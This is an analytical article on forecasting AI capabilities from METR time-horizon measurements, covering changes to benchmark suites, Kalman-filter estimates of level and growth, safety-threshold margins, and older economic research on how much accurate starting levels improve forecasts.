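METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve that in this case may flatten or steepen but never fall. They fitted one shared curve to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also has a difficulty of its own:

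log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ human time) + effect of the task family + the task's own deviation

Here α is an AI model's ability, θ is a task's difficulty, β is a slope that all the AI models share, and f is the curve. This version also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. All the attempts ended the same way for 83% of model-task pairs, whereas independent attempts would have done so for about 60%.

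The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at a task of any given length.

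To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their versions beat a straight line on all 12. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most models the uncertainty is too large to show any difference, and for the strongest ones the fitted curves are almost the same. So the evidence is mainly about how to read progress in the GPT-4 era.

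METR's straight-line method still seems to have measured relative ability well, even where it misjudged the task length that a model could handle. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, the values of α, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once rescaled (an R² of 0.996). In their equation, adding a fixed amount to α multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by the same factor. Equal steps on METR's chart are therefore roughly equal gains in that sense, as long as the labels in minutes and hours aren't taken too literally.

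Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that a single number can describe a model's ability, so their tests do not check either assumption. They also cannot tell what the curve looks like above 30 hours, because METR's tasks were no longer than that, and they see no reason why it should stay straight. If there is another flat stretch in that range, a small improvement in a model could double its true horizon several times.

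### When the test itself changes

Comparisons over several years usually have a different problem, because evaluators replace their tests as models become too capable for them. METR (2026) moved from its original task suite to Time Horizon 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also ran 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite, and the estimated time horizons of some changed considerably.

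| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

GPT-5's time horizon is 1.5 times o3's on the original suite and 1.8 times on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's new figure by o3's old one gives 2.3, which is larger than the ratio on either suite. Even when both estimates come from the same suite, the measured change depends on which suite it is. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with the new suite, although the two trends use mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

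Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimates how the two scales relate. He takes seven systems that METR measured on both suites and fits a line:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, moving to the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the measured changes as they were. Costa estimates b at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. When any single system is left out, the estimate stays between 1.126 and 1.275.

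Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems would usually detect only a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems. His method also treats the old horizons as exact. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of about 1.26. Costa collected his figures in August, after METR had corrected its fitting procedure, which may explain why his slope differs. More importantly, the slope depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%. Without them, the slope in METR's table is only about 1.03. The two suites therefore give fairly similar estimates of progress among recent models and differ mainly on how far behind GPT-4 was. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in the range where Nguyen and Fithian find human time to be a poor guide to difficulty.

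The choice of scale can also determine whether two tests seem to agree. Costa compares six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options and more reasoning. On a log-odds scale the slope is 0.976, so a change on one test appears to match a nearly equal change on the other. The slope is 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. Log-odds are a natural choice for scores that cannot exceed 100%, but Costa notes that this alone does not make the scale correct.

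METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To measure the software's effect separately, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old software and the new. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times o3's with the old software and 2.1 times with the new. Part of this difference is random variation between runs. METR also tested three models on the new tasks, and each model's horizon was almost the same with either version of the software.

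The best protection is to test a range of old and new models on both versions. Costa recommends planning these tests deliberately rather than relying on whatever results already exist. Retesting old models isn't always practical. Some of the older models METR had tested were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. METR did not rerun those three, so its longest trend line still combines their old estimates with new estimates for later models.

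The Epoch Capabilities Index instead handles the replacement of benchmarks by fitting many of them together. Ho and colleagues tested how much the rate of change depends on the choice of benchmarks by dropping random subsets 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for signs that developers were tuning models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on others, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of period matters more, since adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

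Measuring how much systems have changed does not explain why they changed. To link change to the computing power used in training, a researcher needs estimates of both for the same systems, and Costa finds both for only seven of the 62 systems he examined. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose developers release the trained model for anyone to run, has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no public estimate of training compute, including every one released in 2026. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems himself, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. The missing data still make it hard to tell how much of the measured progress came from larger training runs.

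### Seeing a turning point

A speed-up is a change in the rate of change, so measuring one takes at least three estimates of standing. If the three are equally spaced and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the standard error of the difference between the later change and the earlier one is s√(6(1 − r)). With s again at 0.51, that is 1.25 doublings if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.56 if their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the estimates are six months apart and the doubling time drops from seven months in the first period to four in the second. The horizon then grows by 0.86 doublings in the first period and 1.5 in the second. The difference of 0.64 is barely larger than the smaller standard error.

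Combining many models and benchmarks helps to measure change. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew the true rate of improvement. One example has 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. The method fits two connected straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities over time, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set threshold. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when the acceleration applied to all the models. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

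The same method often reports an acceleration when there isn't one. In simulations with a constant rate, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the rate doubles in one period out of ten and the method always detects it. In 100 periods there would be 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

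Applied to the real scores, the method puts a break in April 2024, when the rate rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues set as their threshold. With data from before 2023 included, the factor is about 1.7 and the break comes in the middle of 2024. The original METR study found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast. Because METR used different tasks and a different method, the agreement makes a real acceleration more likely than the false-alarm rate alone would suggest.

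The size and shape of the acceleration are much less certain. METR's estimated doubling time since 2024 is 109 days on its original suite and 89 days on the new one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that four differently shaped growth curves fit METR's results equally well. METR also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, they exaggerate the acceleration from 2025, when models began to pass such tasks.

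## How does an error in today's estimate affect a forecast?

If growth is steady, an error in the estimate of the present level shifts the forecast date for reaching a target by a fixed number of months, however distant the target is. An error in the growth rate shifts that date by more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Let h be the present time horizon, H the target and D the doubling time. After t months the horizon is h × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the wait:

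t = D × log₂(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and each one takes D months. If h is 12 hours (METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6) and H is 167 hours (one working month in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), the target is 3.8 doublings away. The wait is about 15 months if D is 4 months, which is close to recent estimates, and about 27 months if D is 7 months, the long-run figure.

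Now suppose the estimate of h is too high by a factor f. The true horizon is h/f, which adds log₂(f) to the doublings needed:

extra wait = D × log₂(f)

H has dropped out, so the extra wait is the same for a target of one month's work or ten years' work.

| True horizon today | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 15 months | 27 months |
| 6 hours (half) | 19 months | 34 months |
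| 1.2 hours (a tenth) | 28 months | 50 months |

Halving h adds one doubling time to the forecast, and a tenfold error adds 3.3 doubling times, which is about 13 or 23 months depending on the doubling time used. METR's announcement of its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), similarly says that measurements off by a factor of ten change the arrival time by only about two years. In Moss's joint model, a roughly tenfold cut in the 80% horizon delays a one-month target by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve, and a 125-year target by about as much.

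An error in h affects the forecast only if the target is an absolute amount of work. For the best systems to quadruple their present horizon, it must double twice, whatever its current length.

### Errors in the doubling time

If the estimate of the doubling time D is wrong by some number of months, the forecast date moves by that number multiplied by the doublings still needed. In the example, uncertainty about whether D is 4 or 7 months therefore moves the date by 3 × 3.8, or about 11 months. For a target ten doublings away, it moves the date by 30 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a working month. At a doubling time of 218 days, reaching that target would take 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time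 would add 4.8.

The two errors can also be compared at a fixed date. On a logarithmic scale, the error in a forecast made t months ahead is:

forecast error = error in today's level + t × error in the growth rate

Growth here means doublings per month, or 1/D, where D is the doubling time. Doubling times of 4 and 7 months differ by 0.107 doublings a month, so the forecast horizons differ by a factor of two after about 9 months. A factor-of-two error in today's level matters more than the uncertainty about D until then, and less afterward.

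When the estimates of the current level and the doubling time are both wrong, their effects on the forecast date can compound. If a forecaster uses a level of 12 hours and a doubling time of 4 months, but the true values are 6 hours and 7 months, the forecast is 15 months and the true wait is 34. The gap is 18 months before rounding, with 11 from the error in the doubling time and 7 from the error in the level. The level error adds 7 months instead of 4 because growth is slower than the forecaster thought.

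METR knows the trend better than it knows any one model's horizon, because errors that all the models share largely cancel in the slope. The original study put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Over 3.8 doublings, that interval spreads the forecast date over about 9 months, compared with 14 months for a factor of two either way in the level at a similar pace. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, also finds that the levels are noisy and the trend is more reliable. Even so, its doubling times range from 246 to 387 days across types of task, a difference of a year and a half in the forecast date for a target four doublings away.

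These intervals also depend on the forecaster having chosen the right period of history to fit. Fitting only the models of 2024 and 2025 moved METR's forecast for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier, a larger shift than a tenfold measurement error would have caused. The growth rate could also change before the target arrives. Around two-thirds of the doublings between 12 and 167 hours lie above 30 hours, where METR's earlier suite had no tasks. In the original study, AI systems were expected to speed up AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is in the same range. If the doubling time D changes, an error in the level by a factor of f shifts the forecast arrival date by roughly log₂(f) times the doubling time around that date, so the error matters less if growth has sped up by then.

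A measurement error can affect both the level and the slope of a trend. When METR corrected its fitting procedure in March 2026, its estimates of recent horizons fell by up to 20%. That drop alone delayed the forecast date for any target by up to 1.3 months if horizons double every 4 months, or up to 2.3 months if they double every 7. The correction also made the measured trend less steep, which adds a further delay that is longer for more distant targets.

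### Whether a system has already crossed a threshold

A developer decides whether a finished model needs stronger safeguards by estimating whether it is above the threshold now. This doesn't require a doubling time, so the only error is in the estimate of the model's current level.

Suppose the threshold is 16 hours and a model's measured horizon is 12. If the 95% interval runs from 6 to 24 hours and the errors are normal on a log scale, there is about a 21% chance that the model has already crossed the threshold. If the upper limit is instead 66 hours, as published for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance is about 37%. An error that moves a distant forecast by a few months can therefore reverse a decision about today's model.

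A developer that keeps training new models must also allow for growth before the next test. A safety margin, measured in doublings, then has two parts:

margin = log₂(f) + (time between tests + time to get the result)/D

Here f is the largest underestimate the developer wants to guard against. Suppose the danger level is 167 hours, tests take place every three months, and each result takes half a month to arrive. If D = 4 months, the horizon grows by 0.88 doublings before the next result. Guarding against a factor-of-two underestimate adds one more doubling, for a total of 1.88. The developer should therefore act once the measured horizon reaches 46 hours, since 46 × 2^1.88 is about 167. If D = 7 months, the limit is 59 hours. When the doubling time is uncertain, using the shorter estimate gives the safer limit.

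Monthly tests would raise the limit at D = 4 from 46 hours to 64 by reducing the growth part, but they would not reduce an error that recurs in every test. To also cover the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer must set f to 5.5, which lowers the limit under quarterly testing to about 17 hours. A model measured at 12 hours would be only half a doubling, or two months of growth, below that limit, although the central forecast is that it would take 15 months to reach the danger level.

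Limited elicitation is a reason to make f larger than the statistical interval suggests. METR describes the results of its original study as a reasonable lower bound because the team put limited effort into elicitation. The team spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models in the same scaffold with minor changes at most. Anyone relying on public figures can also wait longer than half a month for a result. METR says there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it.

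### Estimating level and growth together

The calculations so far use the level and the growth rate as separate inputs, but evidence about one is often evidence about the other. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had been released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Forecasters need the earlier trend to judge whether the 12-hour estimate is plausible, but they may miss a change of pace if they ignore the new result.

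A standard way to use both is the local linear trend model. It has a hidden level L, here the base-2 logarithm of the true horizon, and a hidden growth rate g. From one month to the next:

L(t+1) = L(t) + g(t) + u(t)

g(t+1) = g(t) + w(t)

y(t) = L(t) + e(t)

The test result y is the level L plus a measurement error e. In the model, u is a one-off step in the level, and w is a lasting change in growth g. All of e, u and w are random, with an average of zero. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates L and g from the results as they arrive. *SpecKCast* (2026), which uses the filter to speed up generative AI models, notes that the filter is the exact Bayesian estimator for linear models with normally distributed noise. The filter also handles irregular gaps between observations, which is useful when AI companies release models at uneven intervals.

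Before a test, the filter predicts the level by adding the expected growth to the previous estimate. After the test, it corrects both estimates in proportion to the surprise, meaning the test result minus the prediction:

new level = predicted level + [P/(P + R)] × surprise

new growth = old growth + [C/(P + R)] × surprise

P is the variance of the predicted level, R is the variance of the test's error, and C is the covariance between the errors in the predicted level and the growth rate. *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models under Forecast Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on credit risk, gives the same steps in matrix form.

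Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 8 hours, a test gives 16, and P and R are equal. The test result is one doubling above the prediction, so the filter raises the estimate by half a doubling, to 8 × 2^0.5, or about 11.3 hours. The new estimate has half the variance of either source, so discarding the trend would have made the estimate of the present horizon less precise.

The test also changes the estimated growth rate. Suppose P and R are both 0.25, so each standard error is half a doubling. Suppose also that the growth rate has a standard error of 0.05 doublings a month, about half the gap between doubling times of 4 and 7 months, and that its error has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the level. Then C is 0.0125, and the surprise raises the estimated growth rate by 0.025 doublings a month. If the old estimate of the doubling time was 7 months, the new one is 6. The forecast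 wait for a 167-hour horizon falls from 31 months to 23, and slightly more than half of that reduction comes from the faster growth.

The variance of a forecast made t months ahead is:

variance = V(L) + 2t × C + t² × V(g) + Q(t)

V(L) and V(g) are the variances of the current level and growth estimates, C is now their covariance, and Q(t) is the variance from future steps and changes in growth. If t is a whole number of months, Q(t) is t × var(u) + [t(t − 1)(2t − 1)/6] × var(w), so possible changes in growth eventually account for most of Q(t).

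C is usually positive for a trend fitted up to the present, because a last result that is too high raises both the estimated level and the estimated slope. If the standard errors are 0.5 for the level and 0.05 for the slope, with a correlation of 0.5, the first three terms at 12 months are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.36. Leaving Q(t) aside, the 95% interval is a factor of 3.7 either way. Treating the two errors as unrelated would give a factor of 2.9, which is too narrow.

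This is a serious argument against fully separating the two estimates. Under the model's assumptions, splitting the same data into one set for the level and another for growth cannot improve on the joint estimate, and it loses the covariance needed to calculate a valid interval.

### Why the two parts remain distinct

The filter still estimates both the present horizon and the doubling time, which in the example are 11.3 hours and 6 months. Another forecaster might accept the test's 16 hours outright and keep the old doubling time of 7 months. The two forecasts would reach the 167-hour target at nearly the same time, in 23 and 24 months. Someone who saw only those dates would miss the disagreement about the model's present horizon, which the second forecaster would put at a 16-hour safety threshold and the filter would put half a doubling below it.

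A long record of results also helps much more with estimating growth than with correcting some errors in the level. If every test overstates the horizon by the same factor, the filter still estimates growth correctly, but it cannot detect the overstatement, because a higher true horizon would produce the same results. The filter also treats each test's error as independent, so its stated uncertainty about the level shrinks as results accumulate, even though the shared error does not. METR's tests reuse many of the same tasks, so they do share errors. Correcting the level requires outside evidence, such as new tasks or a comparison with real work, whatever method the forecaster uses for the trend.

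The model is also useful for judging old estimates. *Gaussian Process State-Space Modeling and Particle Filtering for Time Series Decomposition* (2025) distinguishes predicted, filtered and smoothed estimates. A predicted estimate of the level on a given date uses only earlier results, a filtered estimate adds that date's result, and a smoothed estimate adds all later results. A scorer can compare last year's nowcast with the smoothed estimate for the same date and check the growth forecast separately. The comparison would still not reveal any error common to all the tests.

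### When the old trend misleads

Averaging a prediction with a test makes sense only while the prediction is still relevant. Suppose a new training method raised the horizon from 8 hours to 16 in one step, and growth then continued at its old pace. The filter's estimate of 11.3 hours would be too low, and its doubling time of 6 months would be too short, because the filter attributes part of the step to faster growth. For the 167-hour target, the two errors nearly cancel. For a target of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the filter's date is four months too early.

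Castle and colleagues study sudden changes of this kind in economics, where an unexpected change in the long-run average of whatever is being forecast is called a location shift. They find that these shifts cause forecasts to fail no matter how well the model fitted past data. The shifts can also make nowcasts wrong, because statistical agencies fill gaps in new data with forecasts based on old patterns. In July 2009, during the recession, the UK's Office for National Statistics said its estimates were even less reliable than normal because its models had "broken down".

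They advise making a forecast before each new figure arrives, checking the figure against it, and adjusting the forecasts or switching to more robust methods when the two differ sharply. The filter makes this easy because it gives the expected size of a surprise in advance. In the example, the standard error of the surprise is √(P + R), or 0.71 doublings. A result of 16 hours against a prediction of 8 is 1.4 standard errors away, which is unremarkable, so averaging is reasonable. A result of 64 hours would be 4.2 standard errors away. Averaging would then give 23 hours, which neither the trend nor the test supports, so the forecaster should find out whether the trend has broken or the test has gone wrong. METR's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a measurement error can be as large as a real jump.

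If the jump is real, the forecaster still has to decide whether it is a one-off step or the start of faster growth. One result is not enough to tell. Later results will stay a constant distance above the old trend line if the jump was a step, and move further above it if growth is faster.

In November 2026, METR reported on progress inside Anthropic after reviewing the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of improvement, but that the results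 for unreleased models rule this out.

The choice between these accounts changes the forecast a great deal, even if everyone agrees on today's level. If the step was a one-off that left D at 4 months, the horizon would take 15 months to grow from 12 hours to 167. If the horizon's growth rate has doubled too, it would take under 8 months, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up gives between 5 and 12 months. Applying the speed-up to time horizons is an assumption, because the finding rests largely on Anthropic's own benchmark index. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

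## Does a separate estimate of the starting level improve forecasts?

In two direct tests, on camera sales in 17 countries and on American hotel sales, a better estimate of the starting level made forecasts more accurate. Neither test shows that estimating level and change separately helps, because every forecast compared added a predicted change to a starting level.

### How much of the error comes from the starting figure

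Economists became interested in starting levels because their own estimates of them were poor. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) cites a 1998 study by David Runkle of first and revised estimates of quarterly growth in US gross domestic product. Between 1961 and 1996, the largest upward revision was 7.5 percentage points and the largest downward revision was 6.2.

In the 1950s and 1960s, American business forecasters usually predicted next year's gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) at the end of the current year. They didn't yet have a figure for the current year, so they had to estimate it too. *Summary Measures and Types of Error* (Zarnowitz, 1967) examined eight sets of such forecasts for 1953 to 1963.

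The forecasts of next year's level missed by about $10 billion on average. The predicted changes, which leave out the error in the starting figure, missed by slightly more than $8 billion, or 18% less. Later work often states that about 20% of the error came from the starting figure, evidently because of this difference. The errors in the starting figures were a quarter to a third as large as the errors in the level forecasts, but some of them offset errors in the predicted change. In one of the eight sets, the change forecasts were slightly worse than the level forecasts. Zarnowitz had to reconstruct some of the starting figures because not all forecasters reported them.

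These numbers leave out later revisions. In *Measurement and Presentation of Basic Data*, another chapter of the same book, Zarnowitz measures errors against the first official estimate so that forecasters aren't blamed for revisions they could not foresee. Those revisions averaged $5.5 billion, more than half the size of the forecast errors.

In *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, Cole (1969) took 16 sets of forecasts from Zarnowitz's collection, eight of GNP and eight of its components, and estimated how accurate they would have been if the forecasters had had the revised data of 1965. On average, the preliminary data made the errors nearly 40% larger. This means the preliminary data accounted for about 29% of the error (0.4/1.4), not the 40% that Tessier and Armstrong attribute to the starting level when they report this result.

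Cole's estimates for the eight GNP sets also vary widely around the average, from errors 13% smaller with the preliminary data to errors almost three times as large. No set covers more than 11 years. She found a statistically significant link between data errors and forecast errors in only seven of the 16 sets. In those seven, data errors explained 50 to 70% of the variance of the forecast error.

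Cole's results for mechanical rules are easier to interpret, because anyone can rerun a rule with different data. One rule adds the average past yearly change to last year's level. Its typical error for GNP was $16.4 billion with preliminary data and $11.9 billion with revised data. Most of that difference comes from the starting level, which the rule weights far more heavily than any other figure. No forecaster at the time could have had the revised data, so the improvement is closer to the most a perfect nowcast could have achieved than to what a real nowcast would have achieved.

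A more accurate starting figure did not always improve the forecast. A cruder rule predicts that next year's level will equal this year's, so its forecasts are too low for anything that grows. The preliminary figures for spending on nondurable goods tended to be too high, which partly offset this error, so the rule did better with the preliminary data than with the revised data.

Bad data can also distort the estimate of change. Cole fitted a standard equation for consumer spending to preliminary data and again to revised data, then used each version to predict spending from 1961 to 1964. Using preliminary data doubled the error. About 70% of the increase came from putting wrong current values into the equation. The other 30% came from the wrong data's effect on the equation's coefficients, so correcting only the starting level would not have removed it.

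Forecasters who give a preliminary figure less weight because they distrust it lose some of the information it contains. Cole found that forecasts of yearly change suffered less from data errors than from forecasters' failure to make full use of the latest known level. But relying fully on the preliminary figure carries its error into the forecast, so the better solution is to improve the figure.

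A forecaster can try to improve the estimate of the current level with a simple mechanical correction, such as adding half of the most recent forecast error to it. Tessier and Armstrong cite a 1990 study by Stephen McNees, who found that both mechanical corrections and adjustments by judgement tended to improve economic forecasts, but only modestly.

### Camera sales in 17 countries

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the current level a second time from different data. Armstrong (1970), in *An Application of Econometric Models to International Marketing*, did this for still cameras. A company can run a survey to find out how many cameras people buy in a country, but surveys are expensive. Armstrong's alternative was an econometric model, which estimates sales from the factors that cause them.

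Tessier and Armstrong describe how Armstrong used the model to test forecasts. He worked backwards from the current level to "backcast" average annual sales in 1953–55 for 17 countries. One set of backcasts started from survey data on trade and production alone. The other started from a weighted average of the survey figures (two-thirds) and the model's estimates (one-third). Both used the same econometric method to estimate how sales had changed over the period.

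The average error fell from 30% with the survey alone to 23% with the weighted average, and the backcasts improved for 14 of the 17 countries. If the extra estimate were useless and each country's backcast were equally likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more would improve less than 1% of the time. The countries are not fully independent, because one model produced all the estimates. The result does not depend on a lucky choice of weights, because Armstrong fixed them in advance and every other weighting also beat the survey alone.

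### The American hotel test

Tessier and Armstrong's own test used sales of rooms, food and drink by American hotels and motels. The Department of Commerce estimated these sales at the end of each year and revised the figure as more data came in. For 1968, it first estimated $7.3 billion, raised this to $7.6 billion a year later, cut it to $7.1 billion the year after that, and ended at $6.5 billion in 1971. The first figure was about 12% too high.

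For a second opinion on each year's sales, they built this model:

sales per person = k × B^0.9 × M^0.9 × A^(−0.6) × S^(−0.3)

B is corporate profits per person, M is miles of travel between cities per person, A is the price of a room, and S is the speed of aircraft. The constant k sets the scale. Each exponent is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales change when that factor rises by 1%. Higher room prices reduce sales, and so do faster aircraft, presumably because travellers can get home the same day. Tessier and Armstrong had data for only seven years, 1958 to 1964, too few to estimate four elasticities reliably, so they began with a plausible range for each one, based on earlier studies of similar products, and used the data to adjust the values.

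They then applied the model to 1965–70, using the preliminary figures available to forecasters each year. Their nowcast was the plain average of the model's estimate and the government's first estimate (labelled "survey" in the table). The table below gives the percentage errors against the final figures.

| Year | Model | Survey | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
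| 1966 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 1967 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1968 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 1969 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| 1970 | 11.9 | 16.7 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 10.5 | 4.4 |

Averaging the survey's estimate with the model's cut the survey's error by 58%. In four of the six years, the average was closer to the truth than either estimate alone, because one was too high and the other too low. In the other two years, 1968 and 1969, the model was almost exactly right, and the average was less accurate than the model alone.

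To turn the nowcasts into forecasts, Tessier and Armstrong predicted change in two ways. One used a second econometric model, with the same four factors and slightly different elasticities, and applied it to straight-line projections of each factor. The other extended the average growth of the previous five years, half as a fixed amount and half as a fixed percentage. For each starting year they forecast every later year in the test period, which gave 28 forecasts: seven for one year ahead, six for two years ahead, and so on down to one for seven years ahead.

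When forecasts started from the nowcast instead of the survey, the average error fell from 15.4% to 11.0% with the econometric model of change (a 29% reduction) and from 11.2% to 6.2% with the extrapolation (45%). Starting from the model's estimate alone gave slightly lower errors, 10.7% and 5.6%. So including the survey made the nowcasts more accurate but did not improve the forecasts.

The simple extrapolation had a lower error than the econometric model of change, whichever starting level was used. Even from the survey, its error was 11.2%, close to the econometric model's error from the improved nowcast. In this market, choosing the better method of predicting change reduced error about as much as correcting the starting level.

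### What the hotel test compares

The 29% and 45% in Tessier and Armstrong measure the value of a better starting figure, although the paper presents them as a comparison between decomposition and direct forecasts of total sales. The forecasts they call direct also consist of a starting level and a change. They differ from the others only because they take the starting level from the survey, and both use the same change forecast.

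A test of decomposition itself would need a forecast made without a separate starting level. A forecaster in 1965 could have made one by putting projected 1970 profits, travel, room prices and aircraft speed into the hotel model's formula, which would have given 1970 sales without an estimate of 1965 sales. Tessier and Armstrong do not report such a forecast, but separating the starting level from growth did let them replace a bad starting figure without changing the growth forecast.

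The gain also varied with the distance of the forecast. The table gives the average percentage error from each start.

| Years ahead (forecasts) | Econometric change: survey start | Econometric change: nowcast start | Extrapolated change: survey start | Extrapolated change: nowcast start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7) | 15.9 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 (6) | 18.7 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| 3 (5) | 18.0 | 14.8 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
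| 4 (4) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 (3) | 10.7 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 (2) | 8.3 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 (1) | 10.6 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |

With the econometric model of change, the gain from estimating the starting level separately disappears at four years ahead and becomes a loss at five. More than four-fifths of the total improvement comes from forecasts one and two years ahead. However, the extrapolation forecasts improved at every distance, so the benefit is not always limited to the short run.

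Part of the explanation is that the long forecasts all have early starting years. The survey's error was largest in 1968, 1969 and 1970, and forecasts from those years reach at most three years ahead. Forecasts for four years or more start between 1964 and 1967. The survey's error was below 8% in the three of those years for which Tessier and Armstrong report it, so a better nowcast had less to correct. In the econometric test, the errors of forecasts that start from the survey even shrink between two and six years ahead, whereas Zarnowitz (1967), in *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy*, found that average errors in short-term economic forecasts grow with distance. At five years, an error in the starting figure may also have offset an error in the predicted change, as with Cole's nondurable goods. There are only three forecasts at that distance, so the five-year result could equally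 be chance.

The 28 forecasts provide much less evidence than 28 independent ones would. They use only seven starting figures and seven outcomes, all from one market, so one bad starting figure affects up to seven forecasts, and one unusual year affects every forecast made for it. (The paper gives the target years as 1965 to 1970, but seven one-year forecasts require a seventh year, which Armstrong and colleagues give as 1971.)

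Tessier and Armstrong acknowledge that there is little evidence. They searched for earlier tests of a nowcast combined with a trend and found only the camera study. They urge researchers to be sceptical and to find out under what conditions the method helps, but advise practitioners to consider it. The two studies share an author and use data from before 1972.

Evidence from outside this small literature supports the finding about starting levels. Zarnowitz's *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance* compares forecasts of industrial production with mechanical rules that start from the third quarter. Forecasters at the end of the year often had figures for October and sometimes November, so Zarnowitz reran the rules from November, and they improved considerably. The ratio of the forecasters' errors to the rules' errors rose by up to 50%, which means the rules' errors fell by up to a third. However,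 a November start is also closer to the year being forecast, so this gain reflects both better knowledge of the present and a shorter forecast horizon.

### The claim that decomposition cuts error by 35%

Tessier and Armstrong point out that their average reduction, 37%, is close to the 35% that Armstrong, Green and Graefe found in their review of decomposition in general. The final version of that review covers 16 earlier studies. All of them found an improvement, and the 35% is an average over the eight that measured its size.

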